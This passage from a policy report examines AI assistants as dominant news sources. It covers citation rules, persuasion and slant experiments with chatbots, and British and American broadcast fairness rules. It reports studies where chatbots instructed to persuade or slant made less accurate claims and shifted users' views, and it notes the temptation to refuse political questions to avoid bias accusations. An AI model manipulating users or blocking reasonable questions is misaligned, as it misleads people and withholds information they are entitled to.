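| City daily | Large | High | Company A | Its own interviews with landlords and tenants |
| Free weekly | Medium | Medium | Company A | A lightly edited landlords' association statement |
| Business magazine | Small | High | Company B | An opinion column against the cap |
| Neighbourhood site | Tiny | None | Its two reporters | City figures on available flats, which it obtained first |
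| Rental advice site | Tiny | None | Unknown | An AI-generated article defending the cap |

The assistant could **cite the outlets with the largest audiences**, which in this case are the broadcaster, the daily and the weekly. The developer wouldn't have to judge which outlets deserve trust, and outsiders could check the choices against traffic data. An assistant following this rule would also have been unlikely to miss RÚV. But the three links would contain only the daily's interviews and the landlords' statement, and two of them would go to the same company.

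The rule works badly where a government controls popular outlets. In Carragher and Carley's data, state-controlled outlets receive about 29% of Russia's news traffic. The rule would also become circular if most people relied on one assistant, since an outlet's audience would then depend on how often the assistant had cited it. The neighbourhood site would never appear unless the assistant measured audiences street by street.

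**If the assistant followed reliability ratings**, it would cite the broadcaster, the daily and the business magazine. It would exclude the rental advice site but could still cite the opinion column, because the ratings apply to whole outlets. The Icelandic reviewers met the same problem with Vísir, a mainstream news portal. Every Vísir page they flagged as untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public, in a section separate from the newsroom's work.

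Ratings also have gaps. Yang used a list of 11,520 sites that combines ratings from several raters, including NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, but it had no rating for 28.5% of the news sites that the assistants cited. Treating unrated sites as unreliable excludes the neighbourhood site, while treating them as acceptable also admits the rental advice site.

Someone also has to rate the outlets. A developer would be grading outlets that it pays, competes with or faces in court. A rating company is more independent, but one company's mistakes could then affect almost every answer. Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is especially awkward for a public body. They discuss labels from independent experts, and controls that let users choose which sites to search. Such controls respect people's choices, but they also let a committed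 partisan exclude all other views.

Combining several raters with published criteria and a way for outlets to appeal would be safer. The raters should assess specific practices, such as correcting errors and labelling opinion, since those are easier to check than general trustworthiness. A second model could also check each page against written criteria before the assistant cites it, as Einarsson and colleagues suggest. That would give an unrated local site a chance to qualify based on its work, but it would require extra computing for every answer. The checking model may also have picked up biases in training, so people would need to review a sample of its decisions.

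**Spread citations across owners and viewpoints.** The assistant might cite the broadcaster, the magazine's column against the cap and the rental site's article in favour. Only this rule directly limits how much one owner can dominate, and it takes into account that the same company owns the daily and the weekly. It can also help independent outlets. In the median country, owners with a single outlet receive 48% of news traffic. But in this case the rule replaces the best reporting with an opinion column and an AI-generated article.

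News outlets with separate owners don't necessarily provide different information. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, distinguish the diversity of who produces news from the diversity of what they produce. In interviews with 16 media professionals, they found that AI tools also influence which sources journalists come across. Several independent newsrooms could therefore follow the same leads.

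The assistant can avoid much of this trouble by varying its sources across answers instead of within each one. If five outlets have equally good reports on a national story, it can cite different ones for different users. This spreads the citations among the outlets without giving any user a weaker source for the sake of variety. It wouldn't help when only one outlet has covered the story properly.

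**An assistant could prefer original reporting.** It would cite the daily for its interviews and the neighbourhood site for its figures, and could omit a third source. This brings the user closest to the evidence and credits the people who gathered it. It also prevents the broadcaster's summary from looking like a second, independent report.

Current assistants often fail to cite the original source. Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT covered newsrooms' distinctive content in 54% of its responses but almost never credited the newsroom responsible. The Icelandic reviewers repeatedly complained about answers that cited a secondary report when a primary source was available. Claude's high score on the BBC questions suggests that secondary reports can still be accurate, so answers that rely on them often lose more in credit and context than in accuracy.

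It can be hard to work out who reported something first. If the original report is behind a paywall or closed to AI companies, the assistant can cite one it can read and still name the newsroom that broke the story. A bigger problem is that original sources can be wrong or self-interested. China's state news agency is often the first to report a government decision, and the landlords' association is the original source of its own statement. Knowing where a claim started still helps a reader judge it.

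Local outlets have the most to gain from a preference for original reporting, as long as the search can find them. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, failed Hindi searches often concerned village-level incidents or statements by people the English-language media seldom cover. Developers would need to index more local sites before the preference could make much difference.

### Combining the rules

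Among pages that pass a basic reliability check, original reporting is the best basis for choosing. When reports are of similar quality, an assistant can choose between them so that its sources have a range of owners, and developers can monitor that range across thousands of answers. Audience size is most useful as a warning sign. If an assistant hardly ever cites a country's most widely used broadcaster, the developer should find out why.

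For the rent cap, the assistant would check the neighbourhood site's figures against the city's own document, then cite them alongside the daily's interviews. If it used the landlords' statement, it would link to the association directly and name it as an interested party. It could treat a state news agency the same way, as a source for what the government says. These checks would make answers slower and more expensive, and a two-person site that publishes no documents would still struggle to pass them. None of these researchers tested such a combination, so a developer should compare it with simpler rules before relying on it.

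## How much could one dominant assistant change what people believe?

A biased newspaper columnist misleads only their own readers, and a rival columnist may mislead other people in the opposite direction. If most of a country relies on one assistant for news, nearly everyone gets the same errors, and no source with a similar audience offsets them. A dominant assistant therefore has a duty to be more careful than a columnist, even if it is no more biased.

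Small errors in a dominant assistant's answers can shift many votes. Suppose a country has 50 million voters and 30% of them consult the same assistant before an election. If its answers raise one party's support among those 15 million people by two percentage points, the party gains 300,000 votes. If all of these votes come from its main rival, the gap between the two parties changes by 600,000 votes, or 1.2% of the electorate.

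Now suppose 100 assistants share the same users equally, each with a two-point slant in a random direction. Each moves 3,000 votes, but most of these shifts cancel out. The typical net effect is about 30,000 votes (3,000 times the square root of 100), a tenth of the single assistant's effect.

This works only if the assistants' errors are independent. If half of each assistant's slant comes from training data or search results they all use, 150,000 votes move in the same direction however many assistants there are. Real assistants do have a lot in common. For example, Carragher and Carley found that they rank news outlets similarly.

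Competition also gives people a chance to respond. Epstein and Li (2024) point out in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* that a campaign can answer a rival's advertisement with its own, but can't similarly counter bias in a search engine that handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China.

A two-point shift would be very hard to detect. An experiment comparing vote shares in two groups would need about 10,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of finding it, and an individual user could not detect it. Most of the duty therefore falls on the developer, which can compare thousands of answers from different versions of a model before releasing one.

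### Biased search rankings

Researchers were studying this kind of influence long before chatbots became popular. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Epstein and Robertson gave people a mock search engine whose ranking of results favoured one candidate for some participants, the opponent for others, and neither for the rest.

In the main American experiment, 2,100 people spent an average of about five minutes searching for information about Australia's 2010 election, which few of them knew much about. In the two groups with biased rankings, the number who supported the candidate their rankings favoured rose from 701 to 961 out of 1,400. The paper, which Epstein (2023) included in testimony to the US Senate, reports a 37.1% effect, which is the increase in the number of supporters. The share of participants in those groups who supported the favoured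 candidate rose by about 19 percentage points.

The effect was much smaller among 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election. Support for the favoured candidates rose from 728 to 805 people, a 10.6% increase in supporters but a shift of only 3.6 percentage points. Just 0.5% of participants seemed to notice the bias, although the researchers admit their vague question about it probably missed some people.

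The Indian experiment is a better guide to real elections because it took place during a campaign and its participants knew the candidates. But it included only undecided voters. If one in ten of the assistant's 15 million users were undecided, a 3.6-point shift among them would move 54,000 votes instead of 300,000.

Rankings can also affect opinions on issues. Epstein and Li tested this on artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay, using participants without strong views on the topic. The number who agreed with the side the rankings favoured grew by 18% to 31%. In the AI experiment, it rose from 124 to 155 out of 246.

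It is less clear that a direct answer has more influence than a list of links. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes an experiment that placed a biased answer box above biased search results. Support for the favoured candidate grew by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, an answer box can't respond to follow-up questions as an assistant can.

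### Chatbots that try to persuade

Talking with an AI does seem to change people's political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models instructed to argue for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation.

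A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points on an agreement scale, and a conversation with the same model was 41% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. These shifts don't translate directly into votes, because someone who moves from 20 to 29 on the scale, for example, still disagrees.

Later work suggests that chatbots can also influence voting preferences. *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*, from heise online, reports shifts of around 10 points in some experiments before elections in the United States, Britain and Poland. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions.

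Chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. But it also made them less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Persuasion and accuracy also traded off when a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The false claims don't seem to be what made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make 25 factual claims for one side of an argument runs out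 of accurate ones.

A news assistant is not normally told to persuade, so these results probably overstate its influence. They are still relevant because a news assistant mostly supplies facts. If it consistently picks facts that help one side, it could persuade people without making an explicit argument.

A developer could also change its assistant's influence by accident. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness and about 12.5 points apart in the share of their claims that were accurate. Developers should test how persuasive a model is before each major update and never reward a news assistant for changing people's minds.

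Tailoring arguments to each person mattered much less. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models information about a participant added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5 points. The same slant in everyone's answers may therefore be a bigger risk than a different slant for each user.

### Chatbots with a hidden slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them it might be biased. Participants first learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Most used the model like a search engine, and 81% of their first questions asked what the topic was.

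The biased versions often changed people's opinions, even when the slant went against their own party. The same happened when participants divided a city's budget between four areas. After talking with the conservative version, Democrats took an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who talked with the liberal version took 6.6% away from public safety. People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't.

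On the topics that liberals usually support, the neutral version moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. It may have had a hidden slant, or people may have shifted because they learned basic facts about something unfamiliar. A developer can't assume an answer is biased just because readers on average move one way after reading it.

All of this happened in one short session, with an old model and strong instructions to take a side. An assistant with a mild slant would presumably have a smaller effect, especially on subjects people already know well.

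A reputation for bias might also limit an assistant's influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, a chatbot was less successful at correcting misconceptions when participants had first read that it was biased against their party. Such a warning would protect people from a slanted assistant, but politicians could also use it to discredit an accurate one.

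### Why experiments on feeds have found less

Experiments on social media feeds last longer and take place while people use the products normally. During the 2020 US election, researchers worked with Meta on several studies of Facebook and Instagram, including *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Other teams have since changed feeds without the platforms' help, including Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, and Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

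| Study | Participants | Change to the feed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook* | 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 election | About a third less content from like-minded sources | No measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes and beliefs |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, with a week of altered feeds in 2024 | Fewer or more posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer, 2.5 degrees colder with more (out of 100) |
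| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users for seven weeks in 2023 | Switching X's algorithm on or off | On: views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Off: no significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months in 2024–25 | Five ways of promoting constructive or informative posts | Polarization 0.03 standard deviations lower, and no effect on news knowledge |

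These effects are mostly much smaller than those of persuasive chatbots. One likely reason is that news and political information make up only a small fraction of what people see on Facebook, whereas the participants in Hackenburg's experiments spent about nine minutes discussing a single political issue.

The studies also measured different things. Many feed experiments measured hostility between parties or party loyalty, while the chatbot experiments measured opinions on one specific issue right after the conversation. In its summary of the X study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may change within weeks but that deeper political identities take much longer.

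Results also depend on whether researchers switch an influence on or off. Another of the 2020 Meta studies replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues got the same result when they switched X's algorithm off, but switching it on made people's opinions more conservative. While the algorithm was on, users had started following conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. So the Meta result doesn't prove that the algorithm had no influence, because some of its effects may have lasted after the feed changed. For the same reason, correcting a slanted assistant might not undo its effects.

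The X experiment is the best evidence that an ordinary product can shift opinions by more than two points. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, participants were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties didn't change, though, so these figures don't measure how many votes would change.

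A news assistant is somewhere between a feed and a persuasive chatbot. Users ask it about a subject and read a whole answer, but it isn't trying to persuade them. Its influence is probably greatest on new or obscure issues, where people have few opinions and little else to compare the answer with.

### What short experiments can't show about years of use

In persuasion experiments, researchers choose an issue and pay people to discuss it. Ordinary users mostly want practical help. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document work made up 89.5% of what people used chatbots for in political conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot.

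On the other hand, someone might use a news assistant every day for ten years. The long-term effect depends on how quickly each small influence fades, and a single follow-up after a month isn't enough to measure that. Suppose a slant raises support for a party by 0.2 points each month, and 60% of each month's effect has disappeared by the next. If the rest keeps fading at that rate, the total levels off at about 0.33 points. But if whatever survives the first month is permanent, the total reaches about two points after two years.

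Both calculations leave out rival campaigns, personal experience and the possibility that the easiest people to persuade change their minds first. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content shifts opinions by increasingly large amounts. That finding supports the more worrying calculation, but it doesn't show what happens over years when people also hear from friends, opponents and other media.

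Experiments on individuals also miss changes in what other people write. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about feeds, whose ranking rules can affect what users choose to post. Similarly, newspapers and politicians might start writing for a dominant assistant. Even people who never use it would then see the results, so researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison.

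### The case for an accurate common source

Wide reach also increases the effect of accurate answers. If the assistant persuades 2% of its 15 million users to stop believing a false rumour, 300,000 people are better informed.

If 100 assistants have slants that cancel out, the election result may barely change, but each assistant still misleads its own users. A single accurate source would be better for all of them, because voters also need good information for their own decisions.

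So far, chatbots seem to inform people about as well as web search. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 British participants to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used a chatbot and others a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost the same amount in both groups, and the chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

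Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, got similar results in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those without internet help, but not substantially more than those who used Google.

Luettgau and colleagues also told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support users' existing views, and found that neither instruction changed what people came to believe. This seems to conflict with Hackenburg's results, but Luettgau's team compared a persuasive GPT-4o with an ordinary one, while Hackenburg's compared persuasive conversations with no conversation. Luettgau's participants were also looking up facts instead of debating a position. That is closer to how people use a news assistant, so the result is reassuring, although the sessions were short and covered only four topics.

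A chatbot can inform people better than existing sources when it has good material. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, which used the official voter guide to answer Californians' questions about the state's 2024 ballot measures. Compared with a digital version of the guide, it improved people's answers to in-depth questions and reduced overconfidence. But most news has no official guide that both sides accept, and a shared source can only reduce mistaken beliefs if its own mistakes get corrected quickly.

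### Whether people would come to think alike

Even an accurate assistant might make people's opinions more similar. If everyone closed a tenth of the gap between their own opinion and the assistant's answer, the range of opinions would narrow by a tenth. The average might not change at all, so a test that looked only for a shift to the left or right could miss the narrowing. If the assistant instead moved everyone the same distance in one direction, the average would change, but people would disagree as much as before.

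The experiments described here mostly report averages, and it is hard to tell from an average whether opinions converge. Luettgau's participants moved slightly towards progressive positions after researching a topic, and the shift was almost the same whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Comparing the two wouldn't reveal an influence they share, such as a slant in the web pages and training text behind both.

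There is better evidence that chatbots differ in the sources they use. Suzgun and colleagues see this as a form of fragmentation, since a person's choice of chatbot affects which version of the news they get. But it also means that a country whose people use several assistants probably draws on a wider range of reporting than a country with only one. If that one assistant missed a story, few people would have another source to alert them.

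Wording could also become more uniform. Xia and colleagues found that summaries toned down partisan articles. This may make individual summaries fairer, but if everyone read them, fewer people would see how strongly each side feels.

Some agreement is useful. People in the rent-cap city can argue better about the policy if they all know how many flats are on offer. But if the assistant always mentions slower rent rises before the shortage of flats, many residents could come to care more about rents without having thought about which matters more. To reduce that risk, the assistant could vary the order and say that people disagree about how much each effect matters.

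## What does the regulation of broadcasters teach?

In the twentieth century, a few radio and television stations could reach most of a country, and governments worried about those stations taking sides. The United States and Britain both required broadcasters to treat political subjects fairly. The American rule ended in 1987. Britain still has one, and the channel GB News has spent much of the past three years fighting the regulator over it.

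### The Fairness Doctrine

From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, applied a policy called the Fairness Doctrine. As the US Supreme Court summarised it, stations had to discuss public issues and give each side fair coverage. People often forget the first duty. The doctrine didn't require equal time for each side, though some people confuse it with the separate "equal time" rule for election candidates. A station could choose who would speak for the other side, and when, as long as its programming included contrasting views.

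The main legal test began in 1964, when a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook. Cook asked for free airtime to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld the order.

The Court reasoned from the scarcity of radio frequencies. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, and far more people wanted to broadcast than the spectrum could hold, so the government had to license some and turn others away. Because nobody had a constitutional right to a licence, the government could require those who received one to carry other people's views. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* quotes the central principle, that the right of viewers and listeners is "paramount" over that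 of broadcasters.

Broadcasters had warned that they would avoid controversy if they had to give away airtime after every attack. The US Supreme Court called this danger "at best, speculative" and added that the FCC had the authority to deal with it. A station that avoided controversy would be breaking its duty to cover public issues.

Four years later the US Supreme Court declined to go further and give groups a right to buy airtime for their opinions. It reasoned that such a right would favour those who could pay, and would draw the FCC into deciding case by case who should be heard. A rule that gave parties or campaign groups a right to appear in an assistant's answers would have the same problems.

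By 1985 the FCC was asking whether the fairness doctrine was still constitutional and whether it discouraged speech. According to the Pew Research Center, the FCC concluded that cable television had made scarcity less of a problem and that stations might be avoiding important issues so they wouldn't have to represent both sides. It repealed the doctrine in August 1987. Magarian (2012) notes that a federal appeals court upheld the repeal in 1989 because it accepted the FCC's view that the doctrine didn't serve the public interest. The court didn't decide whether the doctrine was constitutional, so *Red Lion* remained a precedent.

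### Did the doctrine discourage discussion?

The argument that the fairness doctrine discouraged controversial programmes is mostly about cost. Suppose a station can sell an hour of airtime for $1,000. If airing a controversial programme obliges it to give critics a free half-hour, the station loses $500 that it would not lose by airing a music show. The doctrine would then work like a tax on controversial programmes.

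The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa looked for this effect in counts of radio stations by format, such as music, news or talk. Informational formats clearly began to grow relative to others around 1987. In a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they call the increase powerful evidence that regulation can have a chilling effect on speech. The increase is what one would expect if the doctrine had been holding stations back.

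But other things changed in the same years. Music listeners were moving from AM to FM, which sounded better, and AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Satellites made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations. The doctrine ended for all stations at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Hazlett and Sosa also date the start of deregulation to 1981, when the FCC lifted other controls on radio content, which makes it harder to credit the 1987 repeal with everything that followed.

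A count of formats also can't measure how many viewpoints listeners heard. If a town had one talk station that aired both sides of most arguments, and after repeal had four that all supported the same party, a typical listener may hear less disagreement. The doctrine probably suppressed some talk programming, but these data can't show how much, or whether the public was better informed after repeal.

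Developers of assistants face a similar temptation, because refusing political questions is the easiest way to avoid accusations of bias. If a developer is judged only on slanted answers, refusing more of them will improve its record. Anyone who holds an assistant to a fairness standard should therefore also count the reasonable questions it fails to answer.

### Due impartiality in Britain

The *Communications Act 2003* requires Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to set standards that secure due impartiality in television and radio news, which Ofcom does through its Broadcasting Code. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". Broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or include every argument. How much impartiality is due depends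 on the subject, the type of programme and channel, what the audience expects, and how clearly the broadcaster signals the content in advance.

The requirements become stricter as the subject becomes more important:

| Subject | What the broadcaster must do | Where other views can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Any story in the news | Report it with due accuracy and due impartiality, and correct significant mistakes quickly | In the report, or in clearly signposted linked reports |
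| A political or industrial controversy, or current public policy | Preserve due impartiality, and represent alternative views adequately if a presenter gives an opinion | In the programme, or across a series taken as a whole |
| A major matter, usually of national importance | Include a suitably wide range of significant views and give each due weight | In the programme, or in clearly linked and timely programmes |

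Not every disagreement counts as a controversy. Ofcom treats the basic science of human-caused global warming as broadly settled, so a broadcaster can report it without looking for someone to dispute it, which avoids one kind of false balance. But a political question isn't settled just because most of a channel's viewers agree about it.

The guidance also closes some loopholes. If a politician declines an interview, the broadcaster still has to represent that side, for example by summarising its public statements or putting its arguments to the other guests. A presenter can't bring in an opposing view only to dismiss it. The company that holds the licence can't use its programmes to promote its own opinions on political controversies, except those about broadcasting services.

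Ofcom mostly enforces these rules by responding to complaints. It groups complaints about the same programme into a case, then assesses whether they raise a substantive issue before deciding whether to investigate. If it investigates, the broadcaster can respond to Ofcom's preliminary view, and Ofcom publishes its decision. It can also impose a fine.

The number of complaints about a programme doesn't determine whether Ofcom finds a breach. In 2023, two Conservative MPs interviewed Jeremy Hunt, the Conservative chancellor, on GB News shortly before his Budget. Wiggin's *Ofcom holds GB News in breach of the due impartiality requirements* reports that just over 40 people complained and that Ofcom found a breach of the stricter rules for major matters. Tens of thousands of people later signed complaints about the channel's interview with Donald Trump, but Ofcom declined to investigate.

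### The disputes over GB News

GB News, which launched in 2021, employs serving politicians as presenters. The Code bars politicians from reading the news, except in unusual circumstances, but lets them present current affairs programmes, such as discussions and phone-ins.

Ofcom lost a court case over that distinction in February 2025. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, had read out breaking news on one edition of his GB News show and interviewed a correspondent about a different story on another. Ofcom ruled that he had acted as a newsreader or reporter. The High Court quashed both decisions because the ban applies only to news programmes, and a programme can't be both news and current affairs. This was the first such case that Ofcom had lost, according to CMS's *OFCOM decisions quashed following GB News’ judicial review*. Ofcom proposed extending the ban to news items in any programme,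 but dropped the idea after many respondents warned that this would in effect stop politicians presenting anything (Ofcom, 2025).

GB News lost the next case, a court challenge to a £100,000 fine from Ofcom, on 4 December 2026. In February 2024 it had broadcast an hour of audience questions to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Ofcom fined it for giving him a "mostly uncontested platform" before an election. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports that GB News said it had planned a similar programme with Labour, which Labour put on hold when Ofcom announced its investigation. The judge replied that the channel should have made other arrangements, but had "no plan B". GB News is considering an appeal.

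The ruling came almost 34 months after the broadcast, when Sunak had long since lost the election. Stanley (2026), in *A fine old mess*, sees the case as an example of legal process delaying effective regulation.

Ofcom can also be slow when the courts aren't involved. GB News showed its Trump interview in two programmes on 15 November 2025. Ofcom decided not to investigate the first, because a studio panel had offered "alternative perspectives", according to The New World's *Toothless Ofcom lets GB News off the hook again*. A complaint about the second arrived on 11 December, but Ofcom confused it with complaints about the first and didn't open an investigation until 24 April. The chair of the culture committee pointed out in a letter to Ofcom, the House of Commons' *Work of Ofcom evidence session* (2026), that Ofcom aims to complete an initial assessment within 15 working days.

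Critics think the underlying problem is the distinction between news and current affairs. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, cites a study of a week of GB News's evening programmes, in which 39 of the 42 subjects were news events of the day. Chris Banatvala, who wrote Ofcom's original code, co-wrote the study. Mortimer (2026), in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, reports that Banatvala now calls the distinction false. Barnett says the distinction doesn't exist in law, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment, although that case was decided on the wording of Ofcom's own rule.

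Britain is unusual in having serving politicians present current affairs on national television. Painter (2026), in *Politician Presenters*, surveyed regulators in 37 other countries, and 35 of them gave no example of a serving politician presenting news or current affairs on national television. Painter takes no position on whether Britain should change its rules. GB News says its politicians present current affairs, not news, and that it always includes different political perspectives.

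The rules still stand at the end of 2026, but Ofcom faces pressure from both sides. GB News considers it too strict. *WIN* (2026), from the campaign group Good Law Project, reports that a judge has allowed a challenge to Ofcom's refusal to investigate another channel, TalkTV. Ministers say they are considering a range of options.

### Scarce frequencies and concentrated attention

None of these rules covers assistants. Ofcom's rules apply to licensed television and radio services and to the BBC, and the reasoning in *Red Lion* depends on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, a physical limit that the internet doesn't have. A new assistant doesn't interfere with existing ones, and developers don't receive a share of a scarce public resource in return for serving the public.

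Attention could become scarce if most people get their news from one assistant. A developer with that much reach should take extra care, which is a moral reason for it to accept duties like a broadcaster's. An assistant used by 60% of the public should not openly take a political position, though one used by 2% could, as many magazines do.

Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, unintentionally illustrated the difference in October 2026. When an MP cited well-known critics of GB News, Cheshire encouraged two of them to set up a left-wing version of the channel. Barnett objects that the law requires each licensed channel to be impartial. Setting up a rival can work in television, but it would do little against a dominant assistant.

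### One programme and millions of private answers

Ofcom can judge a programme from a recording, but an AI developer needs the whole conversation to judge a complaint about a private answer, because the context can change what is fair. Ofcom assessed the two airings of the Trump interview separately for the same reason.

The developer also needs to know whether the answer was a fluke. Suppose an assistant gives a slanted answer to a question one time in 50. If a reviewer asks it once more, there is a 98% chance that the answer will look fine and the complaint will seem mistaken. If the reviewer asks it 100 times, there is an 87% chance of seeing the slant at least once. A fair ruling would cover both the answer the user received and how often the assistant gives answers like it. Ofcom doesn't need to check how often a problem recurs, because a broadcast programme doesn't change each time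 someone watches it.

Balance across a series is even harder to apply to an assistant. Ofcom allows it only when the linked programmes are aimed at a similar audience, and says in its guidance that a programme at 3am is most unlikely to balance one at 8pm. By that logic, an assistant can't balance an answer that favours the landlords in one conversation with an answer that favours the tenants in another. The answers might be neutral on average while every user got a one-sided account. Variation between users is acceptable only if each answer is fair by itself.

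An assistant might also offer to explain the other side in its next reply. Many users will leave before then, which puts the assistant in much the same position as GB News, which intended to air an equivalent programme but never did. On a major subject, the first answer should already contain the main views, and later replies can add detail.

### What American law leaves to developers

The First Amendment would probably prevent Congress from imposing a Fairness Doctrine on assistants. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave election candidates a right to reply to newspapers that attacked them. Macmillan's *Two Pivotal Court Cases* compares the ruling with *Red Lion*: a station had to give Cook airtime, but a newspaper didn't have to give the candidate Pat Tornillo space, because it had the right to decide what to publish. The Court took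 seriously the argument that a few owners controlled most newspapers and that new competitors could hardly enter the market, but it didn't accept this as a justification for the law. Concentrated attention alone is therefore unlikely to justify a similar rule for assistants.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, and that a state can't override those choices just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. The majority didn't decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the protection would be as strong if a company left the decisions to an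 AI tool.

An assistant's developer could argue that it has a stronger case than a platform does, since the assistant writes the text itself and follows standards the company chose. A government could reply that no person at the company selected or even read the answer. *Moody* doesn't settle this. Until the courts do, an American law requiring balanced answers would face years of litigation and probably be struck down. This is true whatever conditions the government can attach to the AI it buys for its own use. Fairness in assistants that the public uses will therefore depend mainly on standards developers adopt voluntarily.

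### Practices worth copying

The most useful idea in the British rules is that what fairness requires depends on the subject. An assistant should take more care to be fair when explaining what caused the shortage of flats in the rent-cap city than when reporting how many are on offer. If the city is about to vote on keeping the cap, every answer about how to vote should include the main positions. A user who asks for a speech against the cap can have a one-sided one, much as a viewer can watch a clearly labelled "personal view" programme. But Ofcom warns that signalling a personal view doesn't by itself preserve due impartiality, so a developer couldn't excuse slanted news answers by warning users to expect them.

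Assistants should also separate news from comment, claim by claim. GB News's programmes show the problem with rules that depend on the category of a whole programme, since a host can move from a news event to an opinion about it in seconds. A conversation with an assistant can shift at least as quickly, so the assistant should attribute each opinion as it comes up. The ban on licence holders promoting their own opinions is also worth adopting. AI companies have strong interests in copyright law, data centres and the regulation of AI, so an assistant that covers these subjects should treat its developer's position as one interested party's view.

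**A complaints route** would let people challenge answers that no journalist or researcher sees. A user could submit the conversation with one click and add a sentence about what was unfair. The developer would rerun the question, reach a decision and explain it. Ofcom's target of 15 working days for an initial assessment is a reasonable maximum, because the developer would have replaced the model several times by the end of a process as long as the Sunak case. Grouping similar complaints, as Ofcom does, would make the workload more manageable and stop an organised campaign from winning just by sending more complaints. Unlike a broadcaster, the developer could also send a correction to the people who had received a false answer about a candidate, at least where it still had their conversations and their permission.

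Under many of its rules, Ofcom lists past decisions, including cases where it found no breach, so editors can see how it has applied the rule. An AI developer could publish its rulings on complaints in the same way, including the question, the answer, the complaint and the reasons for its decision, with personal details removed. Publishing the complaints it rejected would be just as important, because outsiders could then check whether it treats similar complaints from the left and the right the same way.

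The weak point is that the developer would be judging itself. Ofcom is separate from the channels it regulates, and a court can overrule it, as happened when GB News challenged one of its decisions. A developer could get some of the same benefit by letting users appeal to an outside panel that can publish its decisions without the developer's approval. The panel would have no legal power to fine anyone, but a public finding that the country's main source of news had misled people about an election would be hard to ignore.

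## What does the dispute over neutral search engines teach?

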